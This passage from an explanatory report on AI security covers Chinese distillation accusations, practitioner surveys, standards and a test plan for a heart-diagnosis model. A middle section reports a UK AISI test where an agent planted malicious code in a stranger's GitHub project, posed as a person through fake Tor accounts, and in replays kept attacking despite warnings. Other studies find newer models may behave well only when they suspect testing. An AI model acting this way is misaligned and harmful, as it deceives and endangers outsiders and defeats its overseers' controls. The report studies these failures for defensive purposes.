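On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of American ones. The Next Web reported the accusation in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If the accusation is true, the adversarial participants were customers who collected the answers by asking the models questions.

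In February 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said it had traced the exchanges through IP addresses, payment and request data, and information from partners. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a limit on each account would have caught little. Anthropic banned accounts and built detectors for coordinated use.

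This evidence shows heavy, coordinated querying more clearly than it shows how the answers were used. Anthropic is the injured party and holds the data, so outsiders can't repeat the attribution. Some of the traffic came through resellers, who mix it with requests from ordinary customers in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Query counts also don't show how much a rival's model improved.

Accounts conflict on how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that an unnamed American official called it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, but using false identities to get around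 a ban is harder to defend as standard practice. OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

### An agent that attacked strangers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well new models can hack. In July 2026 it had seven models try to break into simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. It left internet access on and had the developers' safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

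In the worst run, the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution. According to Anthropic's reconstruction, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and decided to plant malware in a project there, expecting the machine to download it. The project's developers had no connection with the test. Mythos 5 opened an account through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, submitted the malicious code and emailed the developers, posing as a person. After an outside programmer warned the developers about the code, Mythos 5 created a second identity to vouch for it.

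The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's general security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic on July 28, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and staff shut down every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being alert. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users involved. It has tightened its rules on internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

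The faulty instructions explain only part of this, because the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had what it needed to succeed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

Both organisations then replayed the incident with simulated tools. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early points in the run. The rate fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. With a similar warning after the attack was under way, the model stopped in only 5% of replays. AISI's study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), started its replays just before the agent submitted the code.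 The researchers added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real, and the agent went ahead every time. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still went ahead in 3 of 25 attempts. When asked directly in the same situations, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. An operator therefore can't rely on questioning a model to find out how it will act.

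Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate may be different on real systems. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 tried this in 0.3% and 0% of runs, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models are better behaved or better at recognising a test.

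Nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI believes it acted to finish its task. This made no difference to the maintainer, since the code was malicious whoever sent it and ordinary review stopped it.

### The European investigations

The European Commission may soon investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly over other tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. The case concerns agents that hacked four firms, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such testing.

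Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) describes the models of two US AI companies as having broken out of their test environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) instead attributes its own cases to a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment, which left the models connected to the internet. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also distinguishes between OpenAI's agents, which found a way out, Anthropic's and Meta's, which were connected by accident, and AISI's, which were given access on purpose. In his view, nobody was monitoring any of these tests.

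### What a case can't show

Each case shows that some attack route was open. EchoLeak showed that an email could get past four separate protections in a product companies were paying for, which no benchmark score could have shown. A good report also shows which protection worked, and the answer is often surprising. For example, AISI's agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks but not past a sceptical volunteer.

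The frequency of such incidents is mostly unknown. AISI could state a rate because it knew how many runs it had started, but that rate applies only to a hard hacking task with the filters off. Nobody knows how many emails containing injections reached Copilot, or how many agent tools contain a hidden line.

Some incidents go unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI's staff overlooked one for weeks, according to a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database. Anthropic reported three incidents from its own tests in July 2026 and later found a fourth. It then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no others as serious. This review was unusually thorough, but Järviniemi and colleagues point out a weakness in this kind of monitoring. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 had reasoned that its target was simulated, and the company's monitor would probably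 have accepted that as an excuse.

Incident databases have the same gaps and some of their own. The AI Incident Database generally accepts only incidents already reported elsewhere, which favours those that involve large companies, cause public embarrassment or interest journalists. It also groups repeats with the same causes, harms and system under the first report, so one entry may represent a single victim or thousands. Trends are especially unreliable because the share of attacks that people notice can change. If people notice 2% of 1,000 attacks one year and 8% of 500 the next, the database gains 20 reports and then 40, so attacks appear to have doubled when they have halved.

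Mandatory reporting could reveal some of what the press misses. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

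However, California's narrow definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, along with models that deceive their own developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An agent that deceives a stranger on GitHub and injures nobody probably falls outside it. The duties apply to developers of large models, not to whoever publishes an email tool or tests someone else's model. AISI voluntarily disclosed its incident a week after discovering it.

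## Surveys of practitioners and the standards they work to

Companies often don't disclose attacks on their AI systems, but their employees may describe the attacks in an anonymous survey. Surveys can also show how much access outsiders have to companies' models and data, which incident reports rarely do.

### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of these, 10 said poisoning was the attack that would affect them most, 6 said model extraction and only 2 said evasion. (The counts for all the attacks add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations had only one choice.) Kumar and colleagues suggest that organisations may fear poisoning because the case of Microsoft's chatbot Tay is so well known. Of the 25 organisations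 that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. One analyst thought such attacks looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on a model, three by evasion and two by poisoning. Two of the evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In one poisoning case, a partner company's employees felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

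Poisoning was again the attack practitioners feared most. Those who weren't worried about it most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, but that wouldn't have prevented poisoning by the labellers, who had access to the data as part of their job.

### Where research and practice differ

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), 271 practitioners described what outsiders could do with their systems. The survey ran from April to July 2023. The researchers compared the answers with what published attacks require:

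- **Poisoning.** Most of the poisoning papers altered 10% to 30% of the training data. But 71.6% of practitioners gave outsiders no access to their training data, although some of them collected part of it from public sources.
- **Model extraction.** Of 40 papers, 35 needed at least 100 queries. About 52% of practitioners allowed fewer than 100 queries or none, 29% allowed more, and the rest didn't answer.
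- **Evasion.** Only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, as white-box attacks require. For black-box attacks, the figure was 34.6%.

These results show that many published attacks wouldn't have worked against a typical company in 2023, but not that the companies were safe. Nearly half of the practitioners (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor. Souly and colleagues also created their backdoor by poisoning far less than 10% of the training data.

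Reviewers often say that researchers mostly study evasion while practitioners worry more about poisoning and theft. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, repeats this finding, but her paper is a literature review with no new survey. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Eight answered a question about attacks on neural networks. Five expected poisoning, two expected evasion and one expected someone to reverse-engineer the model. Even if the sample had been random, five out of eight would be compatible with a true share from about 25% to 91%. The academic half of the study tested whether security exercises interested 15 students, so it doesn't show which attacks academics consider most important.

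The findings are different for generative AI. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three threat-finding methods on a German company's system that uses language models to process customers' emails and attachments. They judged the methods against a list of ten threats to language models that practitioners compiled for OWASP, a software security organisation. Prompt injection is first on that list and disclosure of sensitive information is second. In *The Attack Surface*, a survey by the security firm Darktrace, 61% of respondents were concerned about exposing sensitive data, and 34% about risks to the model itself. Darktrace counted poisoning and adversarial attacks together, so its survey can't show which of the two worried people more. As a security vendor, Darktrace also has an interest in customers feeling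 unsafe.

Practitioners still commonly fear poisoning, but they now also worry about prompt injection and data leaks. Large companies disclose similar concerns. *Unmitigated* (2026) quotes Meta warning investors about prompt injection and the compromise of model weights, and Mastercard warning about data poisoning. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) rates the business relevance of evasion attacks as high for self-driving vehicles and lower for ordinary business analytics.

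### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of the research on evasion assumes an attacker who uses gradients to calculate how to alter an input. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers choose easier methods. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved gradients. A security company also gave them about 9,000 phishing pages that had left its detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the phishers had used tricks that are decades old.

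Attackers can also use expertise instead of calculation. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team needed 608, both relying only on their knowledge of phishing. Real systems also often have several layers of protection, and at Facebook a spammer has to get past all of them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about network intrusion detectors, on the grounds that outsiders normally can't see the models' gradients or send them queries.

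Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove their claim. Their phishing sample contains only pages that the detector was uncertain about, so it leaves out any page that fooled the detector completely. An attacker can also exploit the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. This takes more attempts than following the gradient, but each attempt may take little effort.

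The argument is most useful for deciding what to test first. A company should check that its phishing filter catches old tricks before paying for protection against gradient attacks. The prompt injection competitions support this advice, since people writing ordinary sentences beat defences that had survived automated attacks. But the rarity of gradient attacks doesn't show that a model would withstand one.

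### Why attacks outnumber defences

Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among papers from security conferences, the ratio was 2.1 to 1.

The overall ratio of attack to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. If a paper is counted once for each review that cites it, the ratio is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the black-box review and rises to 1.92 without the certified-robustness review.

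Zhang's explanation of the imbalance is more convincing than the count. A researcher can publish an attack that works once, against one model, under favourable conditions, but a defence has to work against many attacks, including adaptive ones, without making the model much slower or less accurate. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, so defence may look more neglected in the published literature than it is.

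One objection is that researchers have to understand threats before they can stop them. Zhang replies that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when several kinds of attack were already well understood. Another objection is that companies need help using existing defences more than they need new defence papers. Zhang partly accepts this, but argues that private engineering doesn't give the field shared knowledge of what works.

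### What surveys miss

People who answer a survey about AI security may be unusually interested in it or unusually willing to discuss their employer's problems. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and their samples lean towards Europe and North America. In the 2022 survey, practitioners who knew about attacks on AI were more worried about them. A survey with more expert respondents will therefore probably show more concern, even if the danger is the same.

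Practitioners can't report attacks they didn't notice. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. They couldn't use the results because the answers clustered around 50, which suggests many people were guessing. According to Business Journal Daily's *AI Security Company Releases 2026 Threat Report*, 31% of organisations in a vendor's survey didn't know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year, and 53% admitted withholding breach reports. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), 15% of respondents reported an incident with generative AI, but that figure includes biased outputs, which can occur without an attacker.

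Low awareness makes both problems worse. Appel cites a survey in which 24% of practitioners hadn't heard of any of the common attacks it listed. Britain's technology department, DSIT, questioned businesses between August and December 2025 for its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the survey found that about a third of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had security practices for AI.

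### Standards and the law

A customer who can't judge an AI system's security may ask whether it meets a standard, but an ordinary security standard may not cover attacks on models. Companies interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) complained that one such standard had no provisions for threats specific to AI. They said they therefore couldn't assure clients that their AI systems were secure.

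Several newer documents do cover such threats. NIST's 2025 guide defines attacks, describes defences and explains their limits. ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, lists attack techniques and case studies. Kumar and colleagues had called for such a catalogue in 2020. ATLAS helps companies think of possible attacks, but it can't show how common they are. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, and argues that academics staged some of them and that others would have gained the attacker little.

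ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard EN 304 223 on a British code of practice from January 2025. The code drew on a survey by IFF Research (2025), in which 47% of businesses using AI had no specific arrangements for its risks. The ETSI standard covers AI systems from design to disposal. ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to prove that a neural network's output stays stable when its input varies within a chosen range.

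Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must take measures, "where appropriate", against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Grosse and colleagues consider the words "where appropriate" essential, because many systems don't give outsiders the access that a particular attack requires.

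| Document | Status | What it asks for | Measured resistance to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guide | Voluntary | Nothing; it supplies definitions and advice | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Voluntary | Nothing; it supplies techniques and cases | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Threat analysis, secure development, security testing before release | Testing, but no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | A system for assessing and managing AI risks | No |
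| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary | Formal analysis of a network's robustness | Yes, but the user chooses the range |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Mandatory for high-risk systems | Appropriate robustness and security | No fixed level |

An AI system that diagnoses heart disease would normally be high-risk because it is a medical device. Under the 2024 Act, Article 15 was to apply to such products from August 2, 2027. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to August 2, 2028. They also agreed to move the date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

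### Assessing the heart model

Suppose the company that sells the German hospitals' heart model wants to assess the model's security. The assets to protect are patients' scans and letters, the model's parameters, the accuracy of its diagnoses and the availability of the service. The company assumes that the server may be dishonest, that at most one of the eight hospitals cheats, and that nobody colludes.

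The table ranks participants from most to least access. The acceptable results are only examples, because the company has to set its own limits.

| Participant | Attack | Test | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating server | Gradient inversion | Testers alter the model sent to hospitals and try to reconstruct 300 scans from the updates | No recognisable scan |
| Service provider | Running a cheaper model | Clinics mix 300 scans with known outputs into their normal requests | All outputs match the approved model's |
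| Training hospital | Backdoor | Testers who know the aggregation rule control one hospital's updates and plant a trigger | None of 300 diseased scans becomes "healthy" when marked |
| Training hospital | Untargeted poisoning | The same testers try to lower accuracy | Accuracy falls by at most 1 percentage point, including on children's scans |
| Labeller | Poisoning | Testers mark 5% of one hospital's diseased scans as healthy | Missed diagnoses rise by at most 1 percentage point at any hospital |
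| Clinic user | Evasion | Testers change each pixel's brightness by up to 1%, with 1,000 queries per scan | At most 5% of diagnoses change |
| Clinic user | Membership inference | Testers run LiRA on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members | At most 2% of members identified at a 1% false positive rate |
| Clinic user | Training data extraction | The company plants 20 random nine-digit numbers in letters used for fine-tuning | None is among the 1,000 numbers the model finds likeliest |
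| Clinic user | Model extraction | Testers train a copy on 10,000 answers | The copy is no better than a model trained on public scans |
| Clinic user | Exhausting computing power | Testers send ten times the normal traffic | Other clinics still get answers within a minute |
| Letter writer | Prompt injection | Testers write and revise 300 hostile letters | No letter causes an unauthorised action |

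If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce 300 failures only about 5% of the time. A more skilful attacker could still succeed more often. The company should also repeat the backdoor test over several training runs, since Hu and colleagues' results varied widely between runs.

If the model fails a test, the company can sometimes remove the access that the attack needs. For example, it could accept scans only if they come directly from a clinic's scanner, so that users can't alter the pixels. But it can't stop the hospitals from sending updates, because the model learns from those updates. A stricter aggregation rule might stop the backdoor but make the model fail the accuracy test on children's scans.
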